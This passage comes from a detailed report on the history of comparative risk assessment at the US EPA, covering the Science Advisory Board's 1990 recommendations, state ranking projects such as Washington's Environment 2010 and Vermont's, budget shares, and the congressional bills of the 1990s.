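The 1987 cancer group had done the opposite with ozone depletion, ranking it lower because of the uncertainty. New evidence soon favored the SAB's approach. Reilly reported in EPA Journal that in April 1991 NASA found ozone loss over the United States since 1978 to be nearly twice what scientists had thought. EPA now projected 200,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over 50 years, 21 times its earlier forecast.

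But the committee gave no rule for how large the premium should be or how much evidence a risk needs to qualify. Without such a rule, anyone who can describe a vast and irreversible harm can ask for money on the same grounds.

### The ten recommendations

The first recommendation is that EPA should target its efforts at "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which calls for a priority ranking rather than a risk ranking. The committee's three steps were to compare the risks, find out which ones EPA can reduce cost-effectively, and choose the most cost-effective way to reduce them. The fourth and fifth recommendations are to use the results in EPA's strategic plans and budget.

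Three more recommendations concern what EPA measures. EPA should give ecological risk as much importance as human health (the second), improve its data and methods (the third), and find better ways to value natural resources and long-term effects (the tenth). It should also make more use of market incentives and public information alongside regulation (the sixth), and prefer preventing pollution to capturing it after it is produced (the seventh). The remaining two concern other departments' policies on matters such as energy, farming and taxes (the eighth), and public understanding and the training of professionals (the ninth).

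Alm's subcommittee started on the first recommendation by taking 13 problems, nine of them ranked high in 1987, and drawing up 60 examples of what EPA could do about them, such as refundable deposits on tires and batteries. It also proposed criteria for choosing among them, including the size and likelihood of the risk reduction, the cost, the speed, and whether the measure would just move pollution somewhere else. But the committee declined to recommend any specific option, and it published lists of risks rather than the ranking of opportunities it had told EPA to make.

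Perhaps for that reason, the distinction got lost almost at once. In its fifth recommendation, the committee itself wrote of moving money toward the problems with the "most serious risks", though it explained that budgets need not be proportional to risk, because some risks are cheap to reduce. In EPA Journal, Ritter called for a "worst first" policy, and Senator Steve Symms thought the SAB had recommended tackling the highest risk first, which he compared to paying off the loan with the highest interest rate. His comparison actually supports the SAB's wording, because paying off that loan first saves the most per dollar, however small the loan is.

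### Reilly's speech

Reilly released the report at the National Press Club on September 26, 1990, and called for a national debate about it. He based his case largely on the cost of pollution control. In his speech, *Aiming Before We Shoot*, Reilly (1990) said that the country's annual spending on it had grown from $27 billion in 1972 to $85 billion in 1987, and that existing programs would bring it to about $155 billion by 2000 (all in 1986 dollars). Most of the growth would go to cleaning up land, including hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, none of which were on the SAB's high-risk lists.

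He called science "our most reliable compass" for setting priorities, as far as the law allowed, but acknowledged that public values and economic limits also counted. He insisted that neither he nor the board wanted to abandon work on hazardous waste. He also defended the administration's decision to rely on climate measures that made sense for other reasons, such as planting trees and phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals. This fits the easiest version of the insurance argument, in which the precautions are useful whether or not the feared harm occurs.

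His "far-reaching response" to the report was a plan to cut releases of about 15 toxic chemicals by a third by the end of fiscal year 1992 and by more than half by 1995, partly through voluntary action by industry. Each EPA program had nominated its chemicals of greatest concern. The plan followed the SAB's advice to look at specific agents across air, water and land. But it focused on toxic pollution, which had dominated EPA's agenda through the 1980s, and did little for habitats or species.

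### The debate of 1991

EPA Journal asked politicians, scientists, industry and environmental groups whether the country should set priorities by risk and whether anyone knew enough to do so.

Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, rejected the premise that EPA had to choose. She compared ranking to battlefield triage and said that if there was too little money, the answer was to look for more. Senator David Durenberger made the same objection, pointing out that Congress had paid for Superfund with a new tax on chemicals, not by closing other programs. And if Congress repealed the hazardous waste law, the money companies spent on compliance would not become available for indoor air. John Graham of Harvard replied that money was limited, since environmental programs also compete with schools and medical research. Durenberger makes a good point about earmarked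 taxes and private costs, but it is much weaker for EPA's annual budget, where he conceded that trade-offs happened.

Others disputed whether risk was the right measure. Mark Sagoff, a philosopher, pointed out that terrorists had killed nobody in the United States in 1987–89, while lightning had killed more than 200 people. Americans nevertheless worry more about terrorism, and Sagoff thought they were right to, because it violates their principles as well as endangering their lives. Careless dumping of waste offends people in the same way, but radon doesn't. Durenberger argued that Americans see groundwater as something to pass on intact. He said the average glass of groundwater fell as rain 200 years ago, so today's pollution will take generations to reach anyone's tap. If slow and lasting harms deserve extra weight, as they do under the SAB's own test, it is not obvious why groundwater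 pollution belongs in the low band.

Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment, argued that basing budgets on measured risk would leave too little money for preventing new hazards. An analyst can measure the risk from a chemical already in the water, but not the benefit of a laboratory test that stops a manufacturer from ever selling one. The SAB had already partly addressed this concern by recommending pollution prevention and a standing expert committee to look for emerging problems.

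Harwell said that people could rank problems with less precision than they would need to measure each one. That is true when the risks differ widely. Adam Finkel of Resources for the Future, a research institute, used a published claim to show how badly ranking can fail. The claim was that the natural toxin in a daily helping of peanut butter was 18 times as risky as Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, in a daily helping of apple juice. After allowing for some of the main uncertainties, Finkel could say with 90 percent confidence only that the peanut butter was between 300 times more and 30 times less dangerous. He estimated a one-in-three chance that the apple juice was more dangerous. Finkel still wanted EPA to compare risks, but he wanted it to publish the uncertainty with every comparison and to control small risks too when the remedy was cheap.

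Paul Deisler, a retired Shell official who had served on the health subcommittee, compared a ranking to a weather report, useful as interim guidance but not a guarantee. Lash was less inclined than Reilly to treat science as the guide. He thought risk had no meaning until people had decided which harms they cared about and what they wanted to protect from them, and he valued comparative exercises because they made people argue about this openly.

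The same issue carried new polling by the Roper Organization, which complicates a simple contrast between experts and the public. The share of Americans who called damage to the ozone layer "very serious" rose from 47 percent in 1988 to 60 percent in 1990, which brought the public closer to the SAB's view. Concern about oil spills moved further from that view, rising from 38 to 60 percent after the *Exxon Valdez* accident. When Roper asked about solid waste from "litter and trash", 51 percent called it very serious, but only 31 percent did when the question described much the same thing as "non-hazardous waste sites". Some of the gap between public and expert rankings may therefore come from how the problems were labeled.

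The SAB's second recommendation, that EPA give ecological risk as much importance as human health risk, faced particular resistance. Nearly three-quarters of those polled said the main reason to protect the environment was people's health, and only a fifth chose natural places. Senator Durenberger took the recommendation to mean equal funding and called it a stab in the dark. Reducing Risk recommends only equal importance and an "appropriate balance", but his reading was understandable because Reilly had paraphrased the recommendation as calling for the same level of effort.

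### The Integrated Risk Project

In the later 1990s the SAB set out to update *Reducing Risk*. *The role of risk in environmental decision making*, a conference abstract from one of the board's subcommittees, describes the plan as it stood during the work. Four subcommittees and a steering committee were to produce an integrated list of risks to health and the environment and cost-effective options for reducing them. The board thus still intended to rank risks, but publishing them with remedies would bring the result closer to the priorities that its first recommendation had called for in 1990.

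The health scientists still had to settle how to rank at all, and were considering four approaches:

- Start from a pollutant or other stressor and work forward to the illness it causes.
- Start from records of illness and death and work back to likely environmental causes.
- Start from types of source, such as a class of factory, and estimate the cases of illness that each produces.
- Start from a stressor, as in the first approach, but allow for how unevenly exposure falls across the population.

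Unlike the 1987 list, none of the four approaches starts from EPA's programs. They could also give different answers, because the first would miss any pollutant that nobody had tested, while in the second, deaths with several causes would be hard to assign to one pollutant. Morton Lippmann, who had served on the health subcommittee in 1990, was still asking for research money to make comparisons "more definitive" in his later Senate testimony, *Statement of Dr. Morton Lippmann, Professor*.

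## What did the state and local projects do, and what came of them?

In 1987, before the SAB's review, EPA's planning office began a five-year effort to bring risk rankings to the agency's ten regional offices and to the states. Three regions went first. According to Gutenson, Deputy Administrator Hank Habicht saw their results and asked the other seven to do the same. The regional projects were small versions of *Unfinished Business*, and EPA staff did them in-house with little or no public involvement. The states worked much more openly and had their own budgets and legislatures, so their projects are a good test of whether a ranking changes what a government does.

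### From three pilots to about forty projects

Practitioners disagree about which states were the pilots. Gutenson names Vermont, Washington and Colorado. Minard wrote in 1991 that Colorado, Washington and Pennsylvania began the work, from 1987 onward, and that Vermont and Louisiana followed. But he also called Vermont's project one of EPA's pilots. He named Pennsylvania again in a 1996 article in *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future.

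The dates support Minard's account, since Vermont's project began in September 1989, a month before Washington published its risk reports. But Pennsylvania's state project is missing from Gutenson's 1997 list of finished and continuing projects and from a later collection of completed health rankings. It may have started early and never finished, which would explain why Gutenson counted Vermont instead.

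According to Minard, EPA recruited states because the worst risks in Vermont might not be the worst in Louisiana, and because Congress would let EPA change its own priorities only if voters agreed. In return for a grant, a state had to involve outside groups and the public, analyze risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life, rank them, and develop strategies to reduce them. It could decide the rest itself.

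In 1991 EPA wanted at least 25 states to have taken part by the end of 1992. Gutenson's list for April 1997 has 25 states, nine of which had finished their projects. Her full list, which includes tribes, territories, cities and counties, has 42 projects finished or under way, though her text gives the total as 39. The Environmental Defense Fund later counted 142 completed projects, but 82 of these were for individual counties in Mississippi.

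Most projects planned two phases. Participants would first analyze and rank the risks, then compare the cost and feasibility of reducing them and choose what to do. Jones describes how differently states went about the first phase. Maine's steering committee, which included industry, environmental groups, communities and government, worked for three years. A subcommittee spent six months preparing a two-day ranking session, and the participants overhauled its plan within the first three hours. Michigan hired a consulting firm to coordinate separate committees of scientists, citizens and officials, and finished much faster. Ohio's advisory committee published a draft ranking, then changed some of its criteria and the final order after hearing public comments.

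Konisky cites a 1996 comparison of the projects by Feldman, Perhac and Hanahan of the University of Tennessee, which found four common objectives: involving the public, identifying and ranking the greatest threats, setting priorities, and planning how to reduce the risks.

### Washington's clean air law

Washington's project, Environment 2010, assessed threats over the next twenty years, while most projects concentrated on harm from present-day pollution. The risk volume of the Washington Department of Ecology's *Environment 2010* (1989) covers 23 threats to health and ecosystems in 967 pages. The project also commissioned estimates of economic damage but discarded or played down most of them. Minard explains that the participants had little confidence in the numbers and feared that a simple dollar figure would drive every later decision. In July 1990 the department followed the risk reports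 with a 65-page action agenda, and the state held a large "environmental summit" to build support for acting on the results.

According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1028* (1991), citizens and officials from several state and federal agencies independently named air pollution the state's leading environmental problem. The Department of Ecology estimated that three million residents lived in areas with unhealthful air. In March 1991 the state House adopted a version of a clean air bill, *SHB 1028* (1991), and its opening described outdoor air pollution as "the most serious environmental threat in Washington state". The final bill passed the House by 70 votes to 26.

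The law covered much more than factories, which produced only about a quarter of the state's air pollution. Motor vehicles accounted for 45 percent, woodstoves and fireplaces for 20 percent, and outdoor burning for 10 percent. Lawmakers extended emissions tests to diesel vehicles, set stricter limits for new woodstoves, banned outdoor burning in many places, and told the forestry department to halve the smoke from burning logging debris by 2000.

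Gutenson and Minard both credit Environment 2010 with the law, and the project became the standard example of a ranking that worked. But the legislature's own report suggests that Washington would have had to tighten its air laws even without the ranking. The 1990 revision of the federal Clean Air Act required operating permits for large polluters, which Washington, unlike most states, did not have. It also required vehicle testing in more of the state's urban areas.

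The project more plausibly influenced the sections on woodstoves and burning. The legislature's report does not list these among the specific federal requirements, and they fit the project's conclusion that many threats come from small acts by large numbers of people. But federal law also required areas with dirty air to reduce pollution somehow, and smoke was an obvious target. The ranking probably broadened the law and helped it pass, but was not responsible for all of it.

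Lawmakers also paid for part of the new work with new and increased fees, including $2.25 on each vehicle registration and $30, up from $15, on each new woodstove. This let them act on the highest-ranked problem without taking money from a lower-ranked one.

Some legislators did want the state to spend relatively more on the greater environmental threats. *Substitute Senate Bill 5060* (1991) proposed a five-member commission to compare each environmental program's budget with the risk it reduced. The bill named two obstacles to moving money. Many older programs had their own dedicated funds, and the state ran others for the federal government, under federal conditions. A Senate committee backed the proposal in January 1991 and referred it to the budget committee, according to *Senate Bill Report SB 5060* (1991).

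It presumably failed there or later, because a senator introduced a bill for much the same commission the next year. The original bill would also have ended three existing programs, including one for litter pickup. Opponents testified that this was premature, and according to the *Senate Bill Report SB 6036* (1992), the committee's substitute removed the terminations and the commission's funding. In 1999 the Washington State Legislature had another bill before it for a commission to review environmental programs against future threats.

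The Department of Ecology may have had more success with its own budget. Minard wrote in *Resources* that when the department had to make cuts, it used what it had learned from the project to choose the least damaging ones instead of cutting every program equally. This is a sensible use of a ranking, but his account is a single sentence that doesn't give amounts or name the programs that lost money.

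### Vermont's values and its committee of twenty

Jonathan Lash, who would soon co-chair the SAB's review, started Vermont's project in 1988 and hired Minard to direct it the following year. They gave most of the power to a Public Advisory Committee of 20 volunteers. State employees in three technical groups analyzed the risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life, but the committee chose the problems, approved the methods and made the final rankings. When the committee changed the staff's problem list, the technical groups appealed, and the two sides needed several meetings and ballots to settle the dispute.

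The committee began by asking Vermonters which environmental problems were most serious and why. It held 11 public forums and received more than 400 responses to a survey. People said they hated problems that someone else had unfairly imposed on them, that threatened future generations, or that made it harder to live on their land as their families had. From these answers the committee drew up seven criteria for damage to quality of life:

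- aesthetics
- recreation
- economic well-being
- fairness
- future generations
- sense of community
- peace of mind

Vermont's project was the first to make fairness an explicit criterion, and Minard reports that participants found it remarkably easy to apply. It let them count much of the anger people feel about risks they did not choose, which EPA's staff had deliberately left out in 1987. Participants had more trouble with economic well-being, though it sounds more objective. The economists were rarely willing to add up their damage estimates for a problem, because so many kinds of damage had no figure.

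The new criteria could change the reason for concern about a problem. The technical groups concluded that landfills did less harm to health or ecosystems than to the area's appearance, people's sense of fairness and their peace of mind. A ranking based only on health risks would have placed landfills low and left out most of what nearby residents objected to.

After three training sessions and a weekend of briefings from the technical groups, the committee voted in November 1990. It ranked the problems separately for health, ecosystems and quality of life, then combined the rankings using judgment rather than a formula. Most EPA-sponsored projects had not attempted a combined ranking by 1991. Feldman and colleagues later found that the projects that tried it had difficulty.

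For health, the committee put indoor air pollution first, toxic substances in homes and workplaces joint second, and ozone depletion third. Drinking water came fifth, hazardous and radioactive waste eighth, and solid waste ninth. The people who answered the survey had worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution, including radon. Minard wrote that the state's budget was much closer to the survey than to the committee's ranking, the same pattern that EPA's staff had found in 1987.

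The change of opinion in Vermont is less well documented than Jones suggests. Minard himself called the survey informal, and most of its respondents were not on the committee. A proper test would have compared the 20 members' own rankings before they started and at the end. Still, a year with the data quite likely changed their minds. Staff at the Green Mountain Institute for Environmental Democracy, which Jones headed, interviewed participants in numerous states and concluded that such shifts might be typical. Jones added that people who saw only the published results might not change their views at all, which is a serious limit on a method meant to persuade the public.

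Vermont got less out of the second phase. A new governor took office in January 1991 and merged that phase into a general review of the natural resources agency, which was under severe budget pressure. Minard thought giving the committee so much control had made the ranking credible but had lost the project a governor's backing. He judged the immediate effect "positive but still small". The state's Department of Health did start an indoor air program, which closely matches the ranking.

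### California's unfinished ranking

Some participants in California's project doubted from the start that comparing risks was the right approach. The organizers responded by adding groups on environmental justice, economic analysis and environmental education alongside the teams that studied risk. The technical analysis was among the most extensive any project had done.

The project then stalled after the technical analysis. The Statewide Community Advisory Committee never had the chance to review that work fully, and Jones reported in 1997 that "no risk ranking or follow up to the analysis" had taken place. He does not explain why. The added groups gave the committee much more to reconcile, and in its statement in the 1994 report the committee listed economics, public input, pollution prevention, unequal effects on different populations and emerging risks as factors to weigh alongside any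 ranking. Taking all of these seriously would have made the project hard to finish, which may be why it stalled, though this is a guess.

Konisky nevertheless includes California among the states that ranked health risks, with problems sorted into high, medium and low. He and Jones are probably describing different stages. In most projects, technical committees ranked the health risks and a public committee made the overall ranking. California's technical teams seem to have sorted the health problems into levels, so Konisky would have had a health ranking to count, even though the advisory committee never combined health with anything else or set priorities.

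### What 39 health rankings have in common

By the late 1990s there were enough results to compare. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, pooled 39 rankings of risks to human health. Twelve were EPA's own: the cancer and non-cancer rankings from *Unfinished Business* and one from each regional office. The rest came from states, tribes, Guam and local governments. No two projects had used the same list of problems, so he had to standardize them:

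1. He merged the items into broad categories. Some projects had ranked outdoor air as a single problem, for instance, so he combined the separate air pollutants on everyone else's list.
2. He converted every ranking to high, medium or low. He split numbered lists into thirds. Where a project had used more than three bands, he kept the top band as high and the bottom as low, and called everything between them medium.
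3. He gave each merged category one value, using two alternative rules. Under the "highest" rule it took the value of its worst component, and under the "average" rule it took the mean.

The two rules give different results for Arizona, which had ranked asbestos low and both tobacco smoke and radon high. Taking the highest rank makes indoor air pollution high. Taking the average, with low as 1 and high as 3, gives (1 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 2.3, which rounds to medium.

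Konisky then counted how often each category ranked high and averaged its scores across the rankings that included it. He did this under both rules, which gave each category four places, and added those places to get a final order. The table shows his top ten. Where the two rules produced different figures, the figure for the highest rule comes first.

| Category | Rankings that included it (of 39) | Times high | Average score (1–3) | Final place |
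|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | 36 | 29 / 27 | 2.81 / 2.75 | 1 |
| Outdoor air pollution | 37 | 20 / 13 | 2.54 / 2.32 | 2 |
| Lead | 17 | 9 | 2.41 | 3 |
| Food quality | 18 | 7 | 2.39 | 4 |
| Pesticides | 23 | 8 | 2.30 | 5 |
| Ozone depletion | 18 | 7 | 2.28 | 6 |
| Toxic substances | 19 | 7 | 2.11 | 7 |
| Drinking water pollution | 30 | 6 | 2.10 | 8 |
| Accidental releases | 23 | 4 | 1.91 | 9 (tied) |
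| Hazardous waste | 32 | 3 | 1.94 | 9 (tied) |

Indoor air pollution ranks first however the results are counted. Outdoor air's rank depends more on the method: by average score, it is second under the highest rule but fourth under the average rule, behind lead and food quality. This is because projects split outdoor air into separate pollutants more often than any other problem, and usually rated at least one of them high and others much lower. Under the highest rule, a category split into five components has five chances to rank high instead of one.

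Lead's third place is less certain than it looks, because fewer than half of the rankings listed it separately and its average score is based only on those. Organizers who already thought lead was a serious local problem were probably more likely to list it. Konisky himself notes that, in general, a project may include a problem because it is politically prominent, or omit one because it belongs to another agency.

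Jones reviewed the collected rankings in 1997, saw no dramatic trends, and advised against drawing conclusions from them. Konisky's tally shows more agreement on health risks than Jones's review suggested. But the 39 rankings were not independent, because most projects started from something like EPA's 1987 list and they also shared evidence. For example, Vermont's technical groups relied heavily on data from other projects for national problems, including indoor air. If EPA's early estimates for radon were too high, many of the later rankings would have repeated the error.

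Hazardous waste matters most for the argument over EPA's spending. It ranked high in only three of the 32 rankings that included it, medium in 24 and low in five. Participants across the country, many of them from outside EPA, broadly agreed with the 1987 staff that waste was not among the worst risks to health. But the medium category is broad. Konisky converted the ranking from EPA's Region 10 to a medium even though the region had put abandoned waste sites in the fourth of its five bands and active sites in the fifth.

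### New programs, but no transfers of money

Mike DiBartolomeis, who directed California's project, said in the late 1990s that people often cited Washington's air law as a success of comparative risk, but that he had not seen a report of similar results from more recent projects. Gutenson responded in her 1997 article, which lists what came of the projects in 14 places.

In Hawaii, one of the clearest cases, indoor air pollution ranked high and the state set up its first program to deal with it. The state also began testing children for lead statewide, and water in some communities where people collected their own. In Ohio, Governor Voinovich put $500,000 into environmental education that drew on the project's work. In Norfolk, Virginia, agreement on cleaning up the Elizabeth River attracted almost $1 million for monitoring, wetland restoration and other work.

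Many of the other entries describe partnerships and better conversations. Louisiana brought agencies, industry and citizens together for the first time, and the mayors of three Cleveland suburbs began to develop a common agenda. Gutenson thought these relationships were the most profound result. She also argued that tracing actions back to a project was a "fairly meaningless measure of success", because local people took over the work and dropped the comparative risk label. That may well be true, but it makes her claim hard to test. She was EPA's contact for several of the projects, including Washington's and Vermont's.

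Minard was more guarded. In 1991 he wrote that the record so far was good, but by 1996, after studying the state projects with Jones and another colleague, he answered "mixed" when asking whether the process did any good. He found that staff came to understand each other's programs better and that committee members agreed on far more than they had expected, which often produced coalitions for change. He thought this improved management but acknowledged that nobody had tried to measure the effect.

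Jones asked more directly whether a ranking had moved money from low-risk problems to high-risk ones, and he found no case where it had. This was true even in Washington and Seattle, where agency leaders had used their political capital to adjust priorities after their projects. His finding is compatible with Minard's account of Washington's targeted cuts, since a department can protect its most useful programs from a cut without giving them more money. Jones had worked on comparative risk for seven years and wanted it to succeed, so his negative finding is more credible than a critic's would be.

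Later in the same article, he does report numerous examples of a noticeable shift in agency resources. But the examples are new activities, such as Ohio's education money and a collaborative alternative to a proposed ban on clear-cutting in Maine's forests, and he doesn't name a program that lost money to pay for them. The indoor air programs in Vermont and Hawaii look similar. A high rank could help start something new in a neglected area, but nobody has shown that a low rank shrank an established program.

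Jones gives two explanations. First, the second phase of the projects, on cost and feasibility, was never as rigorous as the initial phase, and participants usually abandoned it, leaving only a risk ranking. Second, legislatures and agencies kept setting the real priorities through their ordinary budgets. Air, water and waste programs had developed separately, with no mechanism for moving money between them, and a temporary committee rarely had the political power to create one.

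Two local projects came closer to setting priorities as the theory intended. In northeast Ohio, participants ranked the risks and then looked for issues on which no government agency had taken the lead. The Elizabeth River project's only goal throughout was to clean up the river, so it had a narrow range of strategies to compare. No environmental agency hosted either project, and neither project had to take anything away from an existing program.

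By 1997 many practitioners had lowered their aims. At a meeting that year, managers of comparative risk projects agreed that most of the projects did not aim to shift resources between programs, and Jones proposed redefining comparative risk as a dialogue between people with environmental information and people who make decisions. Judged by the four objectives that Feldman and colleagues identified, the projects did well at involving the public and usually managed to rank the threats, but had much less success with priorities and plans. Konisky drew a different lesson from the projects' limited effect on budgets. He suggested that future projects might rank the available ways to reduce risk instead of the problems themselves, because agencies could more easily use that ranking in their plans.

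## Did the federal budget or the law follow the rankings?

In the early 1990s, EPA's budget proposals gave a larger share to the high-ranked risks, but there is no good evidence that the money was taken from the low-ranked ones. Congress debated for much of the decade whether to make EPA rank its problems, but never passed a law requiring it.

### From 18 percent to 30 percent

EPA began to consider risk in its budget before the SAB reported. According to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), staff preparing the fiscal year 1991 budget looked at how much risk reduction each proposed change would gain or lose. In February 1991 President Bush promised "risk management budgeting" for threats to health and safety. Representative Ritter tried to write a similar rule into the law on EPA's research.

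Shifrin (1992) notes in *Not by Risk Alone* that officials routinely called pollution prevention a top priority, but EPA's 1991 request for it was $11.3 million, less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant on the Superfund list.

Gutenson reports that, by EPA's own count, "higher-risk areas" made up 18 percent of the agency's proposed total budget for 1993 and about 30 percent for 1994. EPA included 12 areas: indoor air, radon, workers' exposure, climate change, stratospheric ozone, pesticides, air toxics, criteria air pollutants, drinking water, polluted runoff, wetlands and other habitat, and estuaries, coasts and oceans.

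A rise of 12 points in one year sounds like a major shift. But Gutenson gives no cause for it, and a share can rise without anyone moving money. Suppose, with invented figures, that EPA has $6 billion and spends $1.08 billion of it (18 percent) on these areas. It could reach 30 percent in three ways:

- Move $720 million out of other programs.
- Add about $1 billion of new money and leave the other programs alone.
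- Cut the other programs by $2.4 billion and add nothing.

Only the first is a transfer from lower risks to higher ones. New legal duties may explain part of the actual rise. The 1990 revision of the Clean Air Act required EPA to write standards for 174 categories of sources of toxic air pollution, which is one of the 12 areas. Money that EPA requested to carry out that law would look like a response to the rankings. The 1993 and 1994 proposals also came from different presidents, Bush and Clinton.

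The shares also depend on which areas are counted. The count appears to leave out grants for sewage treatment plants, long one of EPA's largest expenses. These plants reduce surface water pollution, which the 1987 staff had ranked relatively high for ecology and welfare, so including the grants would presumably have made both shares larger. And because the count combines new concerns such as radon with long-established programs such as drinking water, it can't show whether the most neglected problems of 1987 gained anything.

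Gutenson herself did not present the figures as a success. She used them to ask who was deciding how EPA spent its money.

Reilly had pointed out in 1990 that existing programs were pushing spending toward waste problems. EPA projected that the yearly cost of Superfund-related work alone would grow from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion by 2000, in 1986 dollars. These figures, which GAO cites, combine government and industry costs, so they don't show how EPA's own budget would change.

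EPA had little spare money to offset this. Its operating budget shrank in the early 1980s and did not return to its 1979 level, adjusted for inflation, until 1991. The administrator also could not move much money alone. EPA could shift up to $1 million between programs within one appropriation without formal approval from Congress, but it needed the consent of both Congress and the White House budget office to move money between appropriations.

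### Laws that deal with one hazard at a time

In 1991, GAO recommended that EPA work with Congress to find opportunities to shift resources from less severe risks to more severe ones. Jones uses two examples to explain why EPA's laws made such shifts hard.

The first is a limit on the weedkiller atrazine in drinking water. Staff could compare its risk with that of smoking or driving without a seatbelt, which might help people see it in perspective. But the Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to set standards that protected health, so a finding that smoking was far worse had no bearing on the limit.

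The second is the cleanup of a Superfund site. The law allows officials to consider local conditions and the cost of the cleanup. But the parties responsible for the waste are liable for cleaning it up, not for the radon in nearby basements, so EPA could not bill them for reducing radon instead, even if the same money would save more lives. Jones did not think the laws necessarily ruled out comparative risk in such cases, but he knew of no one who had used it.

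Congress had also left EPA little choice about which hazards to work on. In 1986 it ordered the agency to regulate 83 specific contaminants in drinking water. According to Davies (1995), in Resources' *Congress Discovers Risk Analysis*, 40 standards were due within two years. EPA had to set each one as close as feasible to a level with no known or anticipated harm to health. Towns then complained to Congress that EPA was making them test for chemicals that posed no risk. Davies, who directed the risk program at Resources for the Future, wrote that Congress should not demand absolute protection and then blame EPA for providing it.

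A single environmental statute might have removed the obstacle. The Conservation Foundation had drafted one that applied the same test, preventing "unreasonable risk", to every pollutant wherever it ended up. Supporters of the statute argued that it would let EPA set its budget and research plans for the whole agency at once. GAO wanted Congress to consider creating a commission to study the idea, and the plans to make EPA a cabinet department included bills to create that commission. EPA never became a department, and it still works under separate laws.

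### The bills of the 1990s

Legislators wanted to compare risks for two different purposes. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted EPA to compare the problems its programs dealt with, as its staff had done in 1987. This could help Congress decide where to spend money. Senator Bennett Johnston wanted a comparison, for each new regulation, between the risk it would reduce and other risks. This was a test that a regulation had to go through, and it was little help with budgets.

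*Environmental Risk and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schierow, 1999), a Congressional Research Service review, traces the main proposals. The table lists the parts about comparing risks.

| Proposal | What it would have required | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Moynihan's bill, S. 110 (1993) | A committee to rank the greatest risks to health, welfare and ecological resources | The Senate passed a revised version in 1994 as part of a drinking water bill; the House did not act |
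| Johnston's amendments (1993 and 1994) | A comparison with other risks for EPA regulations | The Senate passed both, the first by 95 to 3; a version became law for the Department of Agriculture only |
| H.R. 9 (1995) | Agencies to identify relative risks, and cost-effective ways to reduce them, within their regulatory programs | The House passed it; the Senate did not act |
| S. 343 (1995) | Agencies to reflect risk-based priorities in their yearly budget requests | The Senate gave up after three failed votes to end debate |
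| S. 981 (1998) | A scientific institution to study relative risks, and agencies to use the results in budgets and plans | A committee approved it; the full Senate never took it up |

Moynihan's provision was the most promising of these. Its 1994 version called for a report on the relative risks of different sources of pollution and on the costs and benefits of reducing them. *Unfinished Business* had left out the costs and benefits, and most of the state projects never finished analyzing them.

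The drinking water bill that included Moynihan's ranking provision also included Johnston's amendment. Davies blamed the failure of environmental legislation in that Congress largely on disputes over Johnston's wording, which legislators tried to attach to almost every environmental bill. Moynihan's provision may therefore have failed because of disputes over Johnston's amendment rather than over ranking.

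The committees that set EPA's appropriations liked the idea of comparing programs because it could help them defend painful cuts. Davies added that the results were broad and uncertain enough that the committees didn't have to worry about losing control of the budget. If he was right, they supported ranking partly because it would not bind them.

After Republicans won control of Congress, the bills of 1995 went much further. S. 343 would have barred agencies from issuing a regulation unless its benefits justified its costs, and would have ended every existing rule after seven years unless the agency reviewed it. The U.S. Senate's *Regulatory Reform Act of 1995* (1995), one of the bills that senators merged into the version they debated, had a title on risk-based priorities, including a section on comparative risk analysis. Senators who might have accepted a ranking of risks could not vote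 for it without also accepting new limits on regulation.

This changed who supported the method. EPA's managers had started it, but by the mid-1990s cities and states were using it to resist expensive federal requirements. Environmentalists called risk analysis, relief from unfunded federal mandates, and compensation for limits on private land use "the unholy trinity", because each could slow or stop federal regulation.

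Two 1996 laws, on drinking water and food safety, included narrower provisions on risk. The drinking water law required EPA to concentrate on the contaminants that posed the greatest risk, a real change from the fixed list of 1986. But it allowed EPA to compare contaminants only with each other, not with problems outside drinking water such as indoor air.

Proposals for a broader law continued into the next decade. H.R. 2694, another bill to make EPA a cabinet department, would have required a comparative risk assessment for each regulation (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

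### The hearing of October 2000

On October 3, 2000, the Senate's environment committee held an oversight hearing on how EPA was using comparative risk. There was no bill to vote on, and Moynihan was about to retire. The hearing record, *Comparative Risk Assessment* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2002), suggests that even the method's supporters expected less of it by then. Senator Bob Smith, the chairman, was keen on the method, but he said that anyone who asks for more attention to one problem gets treated as an opponent of the others.

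Al McGartland, an economist who testified for EPA, said he would struggle to find a program manager who did not know the results of the 1987 and 1990 reports. But he also said EPA did not use comparative risk to order its priorities mechanically and "most likely never will". Laws set deadlines, and EPA had to respond to communities' own concerns.

Most of McGartland's specific examples of ranking came from within a single program. The air office had used rough estimates of relative risk to help schedule its standards for the 174 source categories, and had compared pollutants to choose the 33 that most threatened health in cities. He explained that specialists in air pollution share data and models, which makes such comparisons easier than comparisons between air and water. The main exception was EPA's research office, which used relative risks in its yearly ranking of research priorities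 across the agency's goals.

GAO's *Environmental Information* (2000) attributed much of the difficulty to poor data. An EPA database of health effects lacked basic toxicity data for about two-thirds of the known hazardous air pollutants. Researchers were measuring people's actual exposure to only 6 percent of the 1,456 toxic chemicals that GAO had reviewed.

EPA also knew little about what its programs achieved. In 1988, according to GAO, 141 of the agency's 146 performance measures counted activities such as permits and inspections. EPA's work on Puget Sound rated as a success because the agency had issued every discharge permit, even though officials were closing shellfish beds there at an increasing rate and researchers were finding tumors in fish. By 2000 EPA had 364 measures, but only 19 percent tracked results. Without knowing how much risk its past spending removed, an agency can't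 soundly estimate the marginal risk reduction from spending more.

Lippmann, the SAB's interim chair, gave the most damaging advice. He called comparative risk assessment "an idea whose time is coming", but said that the resources then going into comparisons would do more good if EPA used them to improve its methods and fill gaps in its data. EPA's estimates for toxic air pollutants deliberately erred on the side of safety, while its estimates for common pollutants such as ozone were more realistic, so a ranking that mixed them would exaggerate the risks from the toxic ones. He cited a calculation that controls on vinyl chloride had prevented 6,000 cases of a rare liver cancer, which was considerably more than its historic incidence.

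### What replaced it

Comparative risk faded at EPA without being formally abandoned, and no single event explains why. Efforts to write it into law had failed, so it depended on administrators who wanted it, as Thomas and Reilly had. From 1990 to 1999, EPA spent about $1 million a year supporting state and local projects. That paid for many rankings but was tiny compared with the budgets they were supposed to influence.

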